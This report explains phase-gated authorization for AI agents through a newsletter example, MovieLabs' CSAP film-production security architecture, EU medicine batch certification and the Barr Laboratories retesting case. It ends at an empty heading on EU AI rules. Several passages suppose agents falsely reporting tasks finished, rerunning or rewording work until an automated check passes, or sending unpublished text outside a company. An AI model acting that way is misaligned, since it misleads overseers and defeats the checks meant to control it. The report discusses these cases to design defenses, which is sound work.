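# Phase-gated authorization for AI agents, drawn from film, medicine and software production

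## What a phase gate is

A phase gate is a check that a piece of work must pass before it enters its next stage, where whoever is doing the work may take a different set of actions. NASA (2013) describes "key decision points" between the phases of a space project, at which an official called the Decision Authority approves the move to the next phase. Developers have begun to build similar gates for AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by calling software tools. The gate determines which of those tools an agent may use at a given moment.

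### A newsletter for 50,000 subscribers

A phase is a recorded stage of a piece of work that determines which actions an agent may take. Suppose an online shop assigns its monthly newsletter to an agent, and the work has three phases: draft, review and send. The agent uses a newsletter service with tools like those in Mailchimp's client library, which has separate calls for creating a mailing, updating it, fetching a pre-send checklist, pausing it and cancelling it.

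| Phase | Tool calls open to the agent | What ends the phase |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | Read the product catalogue; create the newsletter; edit it; submit it for review | The agent submits the draft |
| Review | Read the newsletter and the editor's comments; run the pre-send checklist | The editor approves the newsletter or returns it to draft |
| Send | Send the newsletter; read delivery figures; pause or cancel | The service finishes delivery |

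On Monday the agent reads the catalogue, writes the text and creates the newsletter in the service, where only the shop's staff can open it. When the agent submits the draft, the phase changes to review and the edit call closes, so the text cannot change while the editor reads it. She finds a 50 per cent discount that should be 15 and returns the newsletter. Editing opens again, and the agent corrects the figure and resubmits. On Wednesday she approves the newsletter, and the agent can call send for the first time.

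Each of these steps is a tool call, a single request from an agent to run a named function with given arguments. Some calls only read, while others, called writes, change something outside the agent, such as a database record or a live service. Model Context Protocol (2026), the blog of a common standard for connecting agents to tools, describes labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive, so that the program running the agent can approve read-only tools automatically and ask a person about destructive ones. The distinction between reading and writing is too coarse on its own. Creating the newsletter draft and sending it are both writes, but a bad draft wastes a few minutes of the shop's time, while a bad mailing reaches 50,000 people.

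The commit point lies between the two, when a prepared action takes effect outside the workspace and may no longer be easy to undo. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which describes a runtime system for agents, places it where a side effect becomes durable or externally visible, beyond what the system can roll back by itself. For the newsletter, this comes slightly later than the send call. Klaviyo's *Cancel Campaign Send* documents a call that stops a mailing already under way or returns it to draft. *Send campaign*, from Omnisend, another newsletter service, describes a mode that picks a delivery time for each recipient and can spread delivery over 24 hours, so the mailing commits one subscriber at a time. Cancelling after 10,000 of 50,000 deliveries can stop only the remaining 40,000.

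### Authorization and least privilege

The agent authenticates itself to the newsletter service by presenting a secret key, which establishes who is calling. Authorization is the decision whether an identified party may perform a given action. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, separates the two in its glossary and calls the entity that receives authorizations a principal, "the unit of accountability". The everyday use of "authorization" is looser. NIST, the US standards institute, lists more than a dozen definitions in its glossary entry for *authorization*, from a standing privilege to a senior official's decision to let a whole system operate.

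With agents, it is easy to confuse being able to act with being allowed to act, because a working key looks like permission. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal, which the surrounding system must still accept or refuse.

The principle of least privilege limits how much to authorize. Jerome Saltzer wrote in 1974 that every program and every privileged user should operate with the least privilege the job requires (quoted in Seamons, 2017). Phases also limit when the agent holds each privilege. The agent needs the send call for a few minutes on Wednesday, so holding it on Monday and Tuesday adds risk without benefit.

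Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, described the same problem in office workflows: unless software manages permissions as the work progresses, most of them come on too early or too late and probably stay on long after the task has ended. Their remedy changed the form of a permission. Classical access control treats the set of permissions *P* as a collection of triples (a subject, an object, an action), or *P* ⊆ *S* × *O* × *A*. They added two terms:

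*P* ⊆ *S* × *O* × *A* × *U* × *AS*

*AS* is the authorization step that switched the permission on, equivalent to a signature on a paper form, and *U* records how many times and for how long the permission can be used. In the newsletter example, the editor's approval would be such a step, and it could enable exactly one send before the permission lapses.

### The notation

Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues (2026), in *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, wrote a state machine for a bank-service agent, and their definition of it supplies a compact notation for any phase gate. It has three parts:

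- a set of phases Φ, here {draft, review, send};
- for each phase φ, a set *A*(φ) of allowed actions, drawn from all the actions *A* for which the agent has tools;
- a transition function δ, which takes the current phase and the current state of the work and returns the next phase.

An action *a* passes at time *t* only if *a* ∈ *A*(φₜ), and the phase then develops as φₜ₊₁ = δ(φₜ, stateₜ). For the newsletter, δ needs three rules up to the moment of sending:

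- δ(draft, submitted) = review
- δ(review, approved by the editor) = send
- δ(review, returned by the editor) = draft

In every other case the phase stays the same. The editor is the release authority, the person or body entitled to let work pass a phase gate. In the formal model, her decision is an entry in the state that only she can write. If the agent could write "approved" there, δ would still compute correctly, but the gate would be worthless. Lim and colleagues compute the transitions with ordinary code, without using the language model.

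Coding agents already work under rules of this kind. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026), a phase cannot start until the end of the previous one has been recorded, a phase in which agents wrote files cannot close until a security scan passes, and a person must step in after more than three rounds of automatic repair. These rules all belong to δ. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (2026) also emphasizes the allowed sets. Only the execution stage may write to the folder that holds the finished product, and only the archiving stage may write to the project's memory.

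### How a gate differs from a permission list and a precondition check

Newsletter services offer a fixed list of permissions attached to a key. In Omnisend's *How to send an email campaign*, a single permission, `campaigns.write`, covers a mailing from creation to sending. Klaviyo's *Create Campaign* likewise requires the same permission as cancelling a mailing. An agent whose Omnisend key lets it write a draft on Monday can therefore email 50,000 people the same day. A separate permission for sending would help only until the agent needed it, because a fixed list contains no dates and someone would have to edit it by hand for every issue.

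A precondition check blocks a single action unless a stated condition holds, whatever the phase. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes a forerunner, the "prescript", a rule that someone must follow before gaining access and that leaves room for human judgment. Omnisend, for example, sends a mailing only if its status is "draft". This prevents the same mailing from being sent twice, but a copy of it can still be sent. The shop could add a stricter condition, that the editor has approved the exact version being sent. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) goes further and describes each tool by the facts it requires, the facts it produces, its risk level and the authorizations that must be on record. The agent does not see a risky tool until those authorizations exist.

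Suppose the shop tries each control alone, with approval of the exact version as the precondition.

| What the agent attempts | Fixed list with edit and send | Precondition on send | Phase gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send on Monday, while drafting | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Edit the text while the editor is reading | Succeeds | Succeeds, but the new version needs a new approval | Fails |
| After approval, send a different newsletter that nobody has reviewed | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |

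The last row applies if the system stores one phase for the agent's whole session. *A*(send) then specifies an action but not the newsletter it applies to. Storing a phase for each newsletter would fix this, but the gate would then have to inspect each call's arguments, much as a precondition check does. A precondition check, however, protects only the call it is attached to. If the shop later gives the agent a tool for texting subscribers, that tool is unguarded until somebody adds a check, whereas the review phase blocks every tool that isn't on its list.

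### Preparing an action without letting it take effect

When the agent calls send too early, the system can reject the call and return an error, with no message left in a queue. It can also accept the call, record the text, the recipients and the time, and hold the message until someone releases it.

*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back actions it cannot undo. In one example, an agent books a hotel, a flight and a car, then emails a confirmation. The bookings go through at once because the system can cancel them, but it holds the email and tells the agent only that the message is queued. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the other reservations and discards the email. In a test of irreversible sends, it released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones, though this result depends on someone having classified email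 as irreversible beforehand. *CoAgent* (2026), a system for several agents working at once, refuses such calls instead of queuing them. An agent cannot send external mail or make payments until every agent earlier in the order has committed, at which point the system notifies the waiting agent that the tool is available.

For the newsletter, holding is the more useful of the two because the editor can judge a finished object, with its exact words, mailing list and send time of nine on Thursday. A drug manufacturer similarly keeps a finished batch in quarantine until someone has judged it. The UT Austin lecture *Authorization you build* gives the corresponding rule that each approval covers a single exact effect, never a goal.

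But Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a queued message may become invalid if a contact changes or an approval is withdrawn while it waits. By Thursday, some of the 50,000 recipients will probably have unsubscribed. Chen and colleagues therefore test held effects against the user's intent, the agent's authority and the system's policy at the moment of commit.

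### Four questions to put to any gate

Gates differ a good deal from one industry to another. The same four questions bring out the differences.

1. What may a participant do in each phase? The answer is the sets *A*(φ), and the awkward cases sit at their edges. A test mailing to five colleagues does leave the service, yet most editors would want it available during drafting.

2. Who moves the work to the next phase? The agent moves the newsletter from draft to review by itself. Only the editor can move it from review to send.

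3. Where does the system enforce the rule? A sentence in the agent's instructions leaves the agent able to send, and a key without the send permission does not. The technical standards matter here. Under the Model Context Protocol a server may show different tools to callers with different authorizations, but it must not change the list as a side effect of an earlier request on the same connection. An agent's "submit" call therefore cannot by itself make the edit tool vanish from the server's list. The shop could issue a new key for each phase, or let the server refuse the call when it arrives.

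4. How does the system handle exceptions? If the shop has to announce a product recall within the hour and the editor is on a plane, it needs an exception path, a defined route by which an urgent or unusual action may pass outside the normal rule. UT Austin's lecture demands stronger proof of identity, logging and a later review for such a route, and warns against ever reading an absent approver as consent. Where no route exists, participants improvise one. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* had no rule for amending the list of tasks in mid-round, and the agents coordinating the work added numbered amendments anyway, which the authors approved.

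### What gates assume about participants

Production gates were developed for work done by people. They usually depend on the participants being identifiable, accountable, slow and few, and on the work following stages known in advance.

Thomas and Sandhu illustrate the first two with a paper form, sales order 1208, signed by a clerk named Tom. They note that whoever grants an authorization usually takes responsibility for what follows from it. A manager can find Tom and ask him why he signed, but agents are harder to trace. Surapani and colleagues describe short-lived planners and workers whose actions outlast them, and unregistered "shadow agents" that borrow a person's access, so that the systems they reach may record only a generic key. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the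 public how to bind an agent's identity to a human one, and whether that identity should last longer than a single task.

The person at the gate can review work carefully when it arrives slowly and in small amounts. An editor who receives one newsletter a month can read it properly. If the agent writes a separate version for each of 400 customer groups in one morning, she will either delay the work or start approving versions without reading them. Φ, *A*(φ) and δ do not capture this difference in speed and volume. Booth and colleagues expect that the scale and range of agents' actions could grow exponentially.

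The notation itself depends on the assumption about stages, because someone has to write down Φ and the allowed sets before the work begins. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent often receives its authority before its plan is complete, since it may find a resource or choose another tool only after seeing intermediate results. If the newsletter agent discovers on Tuesday that a tenth of the subscribers read Spanish, it might pass the draft to an outside translation service. It would then have sent unpublished text outside the company during the draft phase without breaking any rule about sending the newsletter.

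## Film and television: permissions that follow the production schedule

Film and television productions plan their stages months ahead, which suits a phase gate, but their participants are harder to keep track of. Footage passes between the production company, the studio, effects houses, finishing houses and freelancers, who increasingly work on the same rented cloud computers. A firewall around one company's network gives little protection when most of the people who need the files are outside it. MovieLabs, which AWS describes as a non-profit research venture founded by major Hollywood studios, designed the Common Security Architecture for Production (CSAP) for these conditions.

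CSAP is a specification that companies can build to. It follows the "zero trust" school of security, in which no user, device or program is trusted merely for being on the right network, and it denies everything by default. MovieLabs' *CSAP Part 4* (2023) reduces the scheme to two rules: nothing can join any workflow until the system has authenticated it, or take part in a particular workflow until the system has authorized it. Workflow management, meaning the people and software that schedule and track tasks, requests a permission when a task needs it, and the permission should last no longer than the task.

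MovieLabs wants to keep intruders out and also to protect the "integrity" of the workflow, so that the right participant does each task with the right software at the right time. For example, if a production has settled on version 2021.3 of the editing program Avid Media Composer because a later version changed how workspaces behave, a rule can stop even a trusted editor from using the later version. For AI agents, protecting integrity matters more than keeping intruders out, because an agent that causes trouble often already has valid access.

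### A day's footage, step by step

Dailies are the footage from each day's shoot, which a small crew processes quickly so the director and editors can watch it. In MovieLabs' example, the production first hires the crew, sets up equipment and accounts, and chooses a security level. The crew then agrees on its software and on how files will reach it. After that, the workflow waits for files to arrive from the set. When they do, each event leads to a new authorization rule.

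| Event | What the new rule permits |
|---|---|
| Camera and sound files arrive | Copying the files in and verifying them |
| The files pass verification | Synchronizing sound with picture; uploading the originals to the cloud |
| Sound and picture are in sync | Colour grading |
| Grading is complete | The director's review |
| The director approves | Converting the footage to viewing formats and delivering it |

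MovieLabs' *Introducing Part 4 of the Common Security Architecture for Production (CSAP)* ends the chain with a rule that creative reviewers may stream the dailies only after the director has approved them and the crew has converted the files.

Only one of the five events, the director's, depends on a person's approval. The director is the release authority here, as the editor was for the newsletter. The other four events are arrivals or completed tasks, so software can act on them without anyone's approval. MovieLabs calls the example illustrative and thinks a production is unlikely to use a rule at every step. That seems right, since separate permissions for sound and colour would add little if the same two people did both jobs in one room.

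A second example separates finishing a task from handing it over. When an editor finishes a piece of work, workflow management receives notice that the edit is complete. Another task must then publish the material by moving it into the production's asset storage. Only after that does workflow management request two permissions, one to start the task "submit for review" and one for the review task to read the stored files. Until then nobody has the right to start a review, so a producer cannot watch an unfinished cut.

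### How a request becomes a rule

The workflow manager requests permissions from a separate authorization service. Each request specifies at least a participant and an action and, where relevant, the application, machine, period and files. The service fits the request into a template that the production prepared during set-up, checks the result against global policies, such as those of the studio that owns the production, and creates a rule if it passes. A distribution service then delivers the rule to policy enforcement points, the components that allow or refuse access to a storage system, application or cloud service.

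MovieLabs gives a rule template for computer-graphics artists that fixes the program (Maya, for 3D work), the type of machine and the action (modifying files), and leaves blanks for the artist, the duration and the list of files. A request then fills in one artist's identifier, four days and five files. Listing the files avoids the gap left by the newsletter agent's session-wide phase, because a sixth file needs another request. The rule also resembles Thomas and Sandhu's extended permission. Its timeframe, which either a date or an event can end, partly serves the purpose of their *U*, and the request from workflow management roughly corresponds to their authorization step, *AS*.

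Templates also limit what the workflow manager can do. A malfunctioning manager can fill in a template with the wrong values, but it cannot create a new kind of permission. A more elaborate service could let the manager choose within bounds, such as any duration up to six days.

Global policies override workflow requests. If a studio forbids personal workstations and a request names one, the service creates no rule, even when every other field is acceptable. In another of MovieLabs' examples, security staff suspect a breach in the virtual machines that the editors use, so they write a new global policy, and a request for an editor to work on those machines for 90 days fails. Security staff can therefore tighten the rules at short notice, but *CSAP Part 4* has no matching emergency procedure for loosening them. It also leaves each implementer to decide how to notify the workflow manager of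 a refusal. If an editor lost access the night before delivery, the production would need to have its own exception process already in place.

Production management decides how finely to divide permissions. MovieLabs describes a range from authorizing everyone at any time to authorizing the art director for one hour. It advises against naming "everyone" as the participant, though CSAP itself does not prevent it. MovieLabs' *Production Security* describes three security levels, numbered 100, 200 and 300, and a studio can choose a stricter one for a single sensitive asset. Access follows the schedule closely only when the rules are short-lived, because with long-lived rules CSAP behaves much like the fixed permission lists of the newsletter services.

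MovieLabs' *Recommended Practices for the Deployment of Zero Trust in Media Production* (2024) calls for authorization policies to last only as long as a task needs, where feasible, and then to expire or be revoked. It also recommends managing policies in the simplest way that meets the organization's security goals. These recommendations can conflict, because every one-hour policy adds a request that can fail while an artist waits. Short policies may be more practical for AI agents, since a program can request a new permission for each task in a fraction of a second.

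Enforcement happens outside the participant. Some cloud services can read CSAP's rules directly. For others, an enforcement point can change the service's access settings or filter every request before it reaches the service. Files can also stay encrypted until the enforcement point attached to an editing task decrypts them, so knowing where a file is stored is not enough to read it.

### Picture lock

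Film crews also rely on a much older gate, picture lock, which is not enforced in this way. At picture lock, the people in charge of a film agree that the edit is final and that no shot will change length or position. The sound editors, the composer and the colourist can then finish their work against a fixed running time. Visual effects often start earlier because they take longer, but the effects house also needs the lock to know exactly which frames to complete.

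Editing software will usually still let an editor trim a shot the morning after picture lock. If she removes two seconds from a film that runs at 24 frames per second, every later sound effect, line of dialogue and music cue will be 48 frames late. An assistant has to issue a new cut with a list of changes, the sound editors have to move their tracks to match, and the composer may have to rewrite a cue timed to an action. If a change lengthens a visual effects shot, the effects house must render extra frames. The same trim costs little the day after lock but a great deal after the final sound mix, when it may mean booking the mixing stage again.

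The director, the producers or the studio therefore decide whether the editor can unlock the picture. If they disagree, the decision falls to whoever holds "final cut", the contractual right to determine the released version. On most studio films, the studio holds that right and also pays for the rework.

Picture lock has a better process for exceptions than CSAP does. Everyone expects that a film may reopen, and the change list shows each department what has moved. But the lock depends on people who know how much work a change will create, and who will get complaints from the sound department if they forget. An AI agent with access to the editing timeline could make the two-second trim instantly and leave others to do the extra work. The lock would be only a sentence in the agent's instructions, like the software freezes described later in this report.

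A production could combine the two schemes. Since an event can end a CSAP rule, picture lock could end the agent's permission to modify the timeline. Unlocking would then require a new request, which the production could accept only from the person entitled to order the unlock.

### Netflix's rule for generated material

Netflix applies a phase-dependent rule to the output of generative AI. Kidscreen's *Netflix publishes a policy for GenAI in content production* (2025) reported that the company's August 2025 guidance requires production partners to disclose every use but get legal approval for only some. One of the guidance's five principles is that generated material is "temporary and not part of the final deliverables". A partner who can affirm all five may only need to tell its Netflix contact, according to TV Tech's *Netflix Lays Out Guidance for Using Generative AI in Content Production*.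 If the output will be part of the final deliverables, the partner needs written approval before going ahead.

The same generated image can therefore need different treatment at different stages. Cineuropa lists moodboards, reference images and temporary mock-ups among the uses that require only notice. Showing the image in the finished series requires approval. Netflix has allowed such use. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* reports that *The Eternaut*, a 2025 series, contained the first generated sequence to reach the final footage of a Netflix original.

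ETCentric also notes that Netflix's guidance has a separate section on final output and temporary media. The principle on temporary material was still there in November 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted all five principles. The guidance was still in use in June 2026, but the summary in Marketing-Interactive's *Netflix sets guardrails for AI use in content production* does not mention temporary material, so Netflix may have changed that wording since.

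The rule depends on partners noticing when material changes status, which often happens without a file moving or a task ending to prompt a request for approval. For example, a background that someone generated for a mock-up in the third week can stay in the cut for months because everyone has grown used to it. Netflix also relies on its partners to classify their own many uses correctly. Fortune's *Netflix made 17 minutes of a documentary twice as fast* (2026) reported in July that partners had used generative AI in 300 titles so far that year.

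Other parts of the guidance apply in every phase. Partners may not put unreleased scripts or production images into an AI tool without Netflix's explicit approval. A similar rule would have covered the newsletter agent that passed an unpublished draft to an outside translation service. The principles also apply when a vendor combines several tools or models in its own pipeline, so a partner could not avoid them by having an agent operate the tools.

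### Who uses CSAP, and what it offers for agents

MovieLabs leaves adoption to each company, including its own member studios. It reports that Sohonet, a technology supplier to the media industry, used its security principles to build an identity system for a new Riot Games studio, and AWS has published a series of articles that map its cloud services to CSAP. Neither public example is a production in which permissions open and close with the schedule. In *Securing media production with zero trust architecture*, Stephens, MovieLabs' head of production technology and security, argues for CSAP but names no production that runs on it.

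When MovieLabs last updated the specification, in August 2023, it had also not yet published a planned sixth part of CSAP, and its overview of the architecture lists only five. The sixth part would define a common language for a workflow manager from one vendor to send requests to an authorization service from another. MovieLabs called that language critical. Without it, each production has to connect the two systems in its own way.

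CSAP accepted software participants before AI agents became common. Its approved participants can be human or machine, and all must authenticate. In December 2025, Digital Production's *SMPTE updates its AI report* (2025) described advice from SMPTE, the film and television engineers' society, to adopt zero trust as MovieLabs defines it and to require authentication and authorization even between agents. In *Building Foundations for Trusted and Reliable AI in Media Creation Workflows* (2026), posted on 8 July, MovieLabs committed to documenting recommended practices for interactions among people, systems and AI agents, covering identity, authorization, oversight and operational controls. It does not appear to have published them by early December 2026.

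MovieLabs also took part in a trial of agent-based production that year, alongside the BBC, ITV, the Italian broadcaster RAI and others. The broadcasting trade show IBC hosted the project, which produced the short film *One Small Crawl* and is described in IBC's *FRAMES* (2026). An AI pipeline read the script and the catalogues of film archives. It proposed shots, wrote production briefs and compiled a complete shot list with recommended archive footage for particular moments in the story. Where the archives had nothing suitable, it used briefs for generating synthetic footage. A separate production assistant drew on meeting transcripts and project-tracking systems and could control tools.

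The FRAMES team concluded that human creative supervision "remains essential" and that generated footage still needed substantial refinement in post-production. The team also recorded the models and agents involved and the revisions people made. This record can help show afterwards who changed a shot, but it is not evidence that any agent had to wait for permission. IBC does not say when someone had to approve the work before the agents could continue, so the trial offers little guidance on where a production should put its gates.

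### When an agent reports its own task as finished

CSAP depends heavily on completion reports. In the dailies example, the workflow manager grants permission to start a task when the previous one is reported complete, and that report may come from whoever did the work. If agents took over the verification, sound and colour work, the manager would be granting permissions based on the agents' own reports.

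*CSAP Part 4* does protect the messages themselves. A digital signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, and a secure time stamp prevents the sender from later denying when it was sent. Session identifiers guard against replay, in which someone captures an old message and sends it again as if it were new. Without them, a replayed "edit complete" message might open a review of last week's cut. MovieLabs warns that a misbehaving participant could replay messages if it is registered both to send and to receive them. Many agents would need to do both.

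None of these protections verifies that a message is true. Suppose an agent has synchronized only 180 of the day's 200 clips but reports that it has finished. The message is authentic, intact and on time, so the workflow manager requests the next permission, the authorization service approves the request, and colour grading starts on incomplete material. Authenticating the source of automated policies, as the 2024 recommended practices advise, would not prevent this, because the request comes from the genuine workflow manager. CSAP deliberately leaves the design of workflow management open, so it does not specify how the manager determines that a task is complete.

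The harm from a false report depends on what it allows to happen next. In the edit-to-review example, the workflow manager can catch an agent that falsely claims to have published a cut by checking the storage system for the files. An agent that publishes a cut with a scene missing will pass that check, but the reviewer will notice the gap, lose perhaps an hour and send the cut back. Likewise, the director sees poor colour work before anyone else receives it.

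Verifying the camera files is dangerous, although it looks like the most routine step. Film crews erase and reuse camera cards once they have verified copies of the footage. If an agent reports a check it never ran and the crew then erases the cards, the day's work may be lost. This irreversible step comes hours before the director's approval, the only human decision in the sequence.

That risk is easy to address. Crews verify a copy by comparing checksums, short values computed from a file's contents, on the card and on the copy. The workflow manager can have a separate program compute them and treat the agent's message only as a request to run the check. No such calculation can show that an edit is finished or a scene is well graded. A production can still let an agent's report open a review, which is easy to undo, and require a person's decision before anything is erased or leaves the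 production. It should also avoid giving one agent both the editing and publishing tasks, because that agent would then produce both of the events that are supposed to precede a review.

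## Medicines: batches held until a named person certifies them

Measuring a tablet's dose destroys the tablet, so a manufacturer can test only a few from each batch and must judge the rest from production records. In the European Union, it must also hold every finished batch until a Qualified Person (QP), a named individual with legal responsibility for the decision, certifies it. The European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), part of the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines, describes this process and took effect in April 2016.

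### One batch of tablets

Suppose a company presses a batch of 300,000 paracetamol tablets at one plant and packs them at another. Its marketing authorization, the licence to sell the product, describes the manufacturing process and sets the limits the finished tablets must meet. The batch passes through four statuses.

| Status | What the company may do with the batch | What ends the status |
|---|---|---|
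| In production | Blend, press and pack; test samples along the way | Packing is complete |
| Quarantine | Store it; test it; investigate problems; move it to another approved site | The QP certifies the batch, or the company rejects it |
| Certified | Notify the warehouse; transfer the batch to saleable stock | The warehouse makes the transfer |
| Saleable stock | Sell, supply or export it | The last packs leave |

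Before certification, the company can send the quarantined packed tablets to a distribution warehouse that the regulator has approved for the purpose, but not to a pharmacy. In the notation used for the newsletter, *A*(quarantine) includes shipping only to certain destinations, so whoever enforces the rule has to check where the pallet is going. Quarantine applies to each batch separately, so batch 42 stays in quarantine when batch 41 is certified.

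Annex 16 calls for safeguards that keep uncertified batches out of saleable stock, and lets the company choose between physical and electronic ones. A physical safeguard might be a separate storage area with labelled pallets, which works only if the warehouse staff read the labels. An electronic one might be a stock-control system that blocks delivery notes for quarantined batch numbers. Either kind has to stay in place while the batch travels between sites.

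After the QP certifies a batch, the warehouse must receive a "formal and unambiguous" notice before it can transfer the batch to saleable stock. A chemist's remark that the results look fine is not enough. The commit point comes when the packs leave, because afterwards the company can only recall them. The QP records each certification in a register, which the company keeps for at least five years, so that investigators can quickly find out who certified a defective batch.

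### What the Qualified Person must do personally

The QP must personally ensure only three things: that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra duties under national law, and that the register records the certification. Trained staff or outside firms may handle 21 other tasks, including auditing suppliers, completing the batch records, comparing test results with the registered limits and taking any investigation far enough to support a decision.

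The QP remains responsible for delegated tasks, including the chemistry, although it seems odd that only the clerical duties must be done personally. The certificate states that "all the manufacturing stages" complied with GMP and, within the EU, with the marketing authorization. One person could not have watched all of those stages, and Annex 16 accepts that the QP will rely on other people's work, provided there is "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded".

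When relying on an outside audit, the QP should have access to the documents behind the report, ensure that somebody has assessed and approved the report in writing, and know the result of any audit critical to product quality before certifying the batches it affects. The company must also repeat its audits at intervals based on risk. If the tablets come from a country that has no mutual recognition agreement with the EU, the QP cannot rely on the exporter's laboratory results alone, and the importer must arrange a full analysis inside the EU.

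One QP can pass responsibility to another, but only in writing. The QP at the packing plant can take responsibility for packing by signing a confirmation that it complied with the rules. A formal agreement between the two QPs must also state who assesses the effect of any deviation, so that neither assumes the other did it.

An AI agent does not fit easily into this arrangement, because the annex allows delegation to "appropriately trained personnel or third parties" and an agent is neither. A member of staff could use an agent to compile the batch record, but would still be the QP's delegate and have to answer for the record.

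### The American quality unit

US rules make a department responsible for the gate. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* (2019) requires every manufacturer to have a quality control unit with the "authority to approve or reject" ingredients, containers, in-process materials, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit can stop a bad powder blend before anyone presses it into 300,000 tablets. eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* also requires the unit to review and approve all production and control records.

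Both systems hold a batch until somebody approves it. They differ mainly in whether a department or a single QP signs. A department can cover more easily for an absent colleague, but a certificate with one name on it makes it harder for anyone involved to say that somebody else was checking.

The US rules also distinguish reprocessing a failed product from retesting it. A manufacturer must reject a product that fails its specification, though it may reprocess the material and test the result. Unlike retesting the same tablets, reprocessing changes the product, so the new test is not a repeat of the one it failed.

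### When something goes wrong before release

Suppose the dryer ran five degrees too hot for twenty minutes. The batch has departed from the registered process, but the QP may still be able to certify it. Annex 16 allows this for an unexpected deviation in manufacturing or testing if the ingredients, packaging and tablets all meet their registered specifications. Someone must investigate the deviation thoroughly and correct its root cause. A risk assessment must also show that any effect on quality, safety or efficacy is negligible, and the company must consider adding the batch to its stability programme, which tests stored samples for deterioration.

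The exception therefore covers deviations in the manufacturing process, but not defects in the finished tablets. Tablets that contain too little paracetamol cannot be certified, even if the company can explain what happened with the dryer. The deviation must also be unexpected, so a company that prefers the hotter setting cannot keep reporting it as a deviation, and may need to apply for a change to its marketing authorization before it continues. Annex 16 contains no faster route for an urgent order, although the company can save transport time by shipping the batch under quarantine while the tests are still running.

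An investigation often begins with one bad laboratory result. *United States of America v. Barr Laboratories Inc* (1993), decided by the US District Court for the District of New Jersey, gives the fullest account of what should happen next. The analyst reports the result to a supervisor, and together they review the notebook, the calculations and the instrument, recording each step. Their findings determine whether a retest is legitimate.

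| Finding | What the laboratory may do |
|---|---|
| Laboratory error, such as a wrong calculation | Retest, and let the new result replace the old one |
| No clear cause | Retest more extensively, and weigh the first result with the others |
| A mistake or a faulty process in manufacturing | Accept the bad result, since more tests cannot improve the product |

Several bad results, or a mix-up between products, call for a wider investigation that involves the quality unit and covers other batches that may have the same problem. The court gave companies thirty business days for any investigation.

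### Barr Laboratories

Barr made generic drugs in New Jersey and New York. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) criticized its testing in 1989, 1991 and 1992, and the government then sued. Judge Alfred Wolin found that until recently Barr had released batches based on selective data and had not properly investigated failures. Its practice was to discard a failing first result when a retest passed.

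By the time of the hearing, Barr had adopted a stricter procedure for chemical tests. If an investigation found no cause for a bad result, two more analysts retested the same sample. Barr released the batch if both retests passed and the average of all three results was within the limits. Wolin rejected this as well. With limits of 90 to 110, results of 89, 91 and 91 would pass, because they average 90.3. One witness called it a "real gamble" to assume from such figures that the true value was 91, since the instrument's imprecision alone could explain the differences between the three results.

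Judge Wolin did not accept the government's position either. Its expert would have failed a batch if one tablet in a million gave a bad result, which Wolin thought extreme. He declined to set a number of retests, because the right number depends on the product's history and the batch's other results. An FDA inspector had testified that passing five tests out of six would not be enough to dismiss a bad result, but that seven out of eight might be. Wolin required each company to decide in advance when testing ends, and to reject the batch if the results are still unsatisfactory.

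Wolin ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it had shown that its processes made them reliably. He also ordered recalls, including one of a batch of aspirin with codeine. One of the first ten tablets tested from that batch had 64.8% of the labelled codeine dose, below the 75% minimum for any tablet. Barr tested fifty more tablets, all of which passed, and released the batch. Wolin ordered the recall because nothing suggested that the first ten tablets were unrepresentative and the product had a history of uneven doses.

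Another batch stayed on the market despite failing two kinds of test. Barr had investigated those failures thoroughly and found, among other things, that analysts had not followed the testing protocol. In these two cases, the judge evidently gave more weight to the quality of the explanation than to the number of passing results.

### The arithmetic of trying again

BioPharm International describes the worst version of this practice, "testing into compliance", as testing a lot repeatedly until one sample passes and then accepting the lot on that result. Suppose a bad batch passes any single test with probability *p*, and the tests are independent. All *n* tests fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one pass is

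1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.05 and ten tries, this is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

| Tries | Chance that a bad batch passes at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

Barr's later procedure was not as bad as this, because it required both retests to pass. A batch with a 5 per cent chance of passing each test would pass both once in 400 cases. The procedure was weak on borderline batches. A batch with a 50 per cent chance of passing each test would pass both retests a quarter of the time, and the average would catch only some of those cases.

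Repeating a test also weakens the evidence that a pass provides. Suppose a good batch passes 95 per cent of the time and a bad one 5 per cent. If the batch is tested once, a pass is 19 times as likely to come from a good batch as from a bad one. In ten tries, a good batch is almost certain to pass at least once, but a bad one has a 40 per cent chance of doing so, and the ratio falls to about 2.5. A QP who sees only the passing result cannot tell which ratio applies, so the record has to include every attempt.

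A laboratory has practical reasons not to test a batch a hundred times, since each test takes an analyst's time and uses up material, and a supervisor will eventually ask about the repeated tests. An agent can easily make a hundred tries, because repeating an automated check takes seconds and costs almost nothing. The formula may understate the problem because it assumes that *p* stays the same. An agent that reads the error message can reword its document after each failure until the check accepts it, without correcting the underlying fault. The bank-service experiment described later in this report measured how often agents retry.

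Limiting the number of tries would help, but the drug industry's rule is better because it requires a reason. A gate for agents could likewise move the work into an "under investigation" phase after the first failure. The work would stay there, and the agent could not rerun the check, until someone other than the agent had recorded a cause. Rerunning an unreliable test on the same version until it passes is testing into compliance, but fixing the program and then testing the new version is closer to reprocessing, which is legitimate.

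### The EU's draft rules on AI

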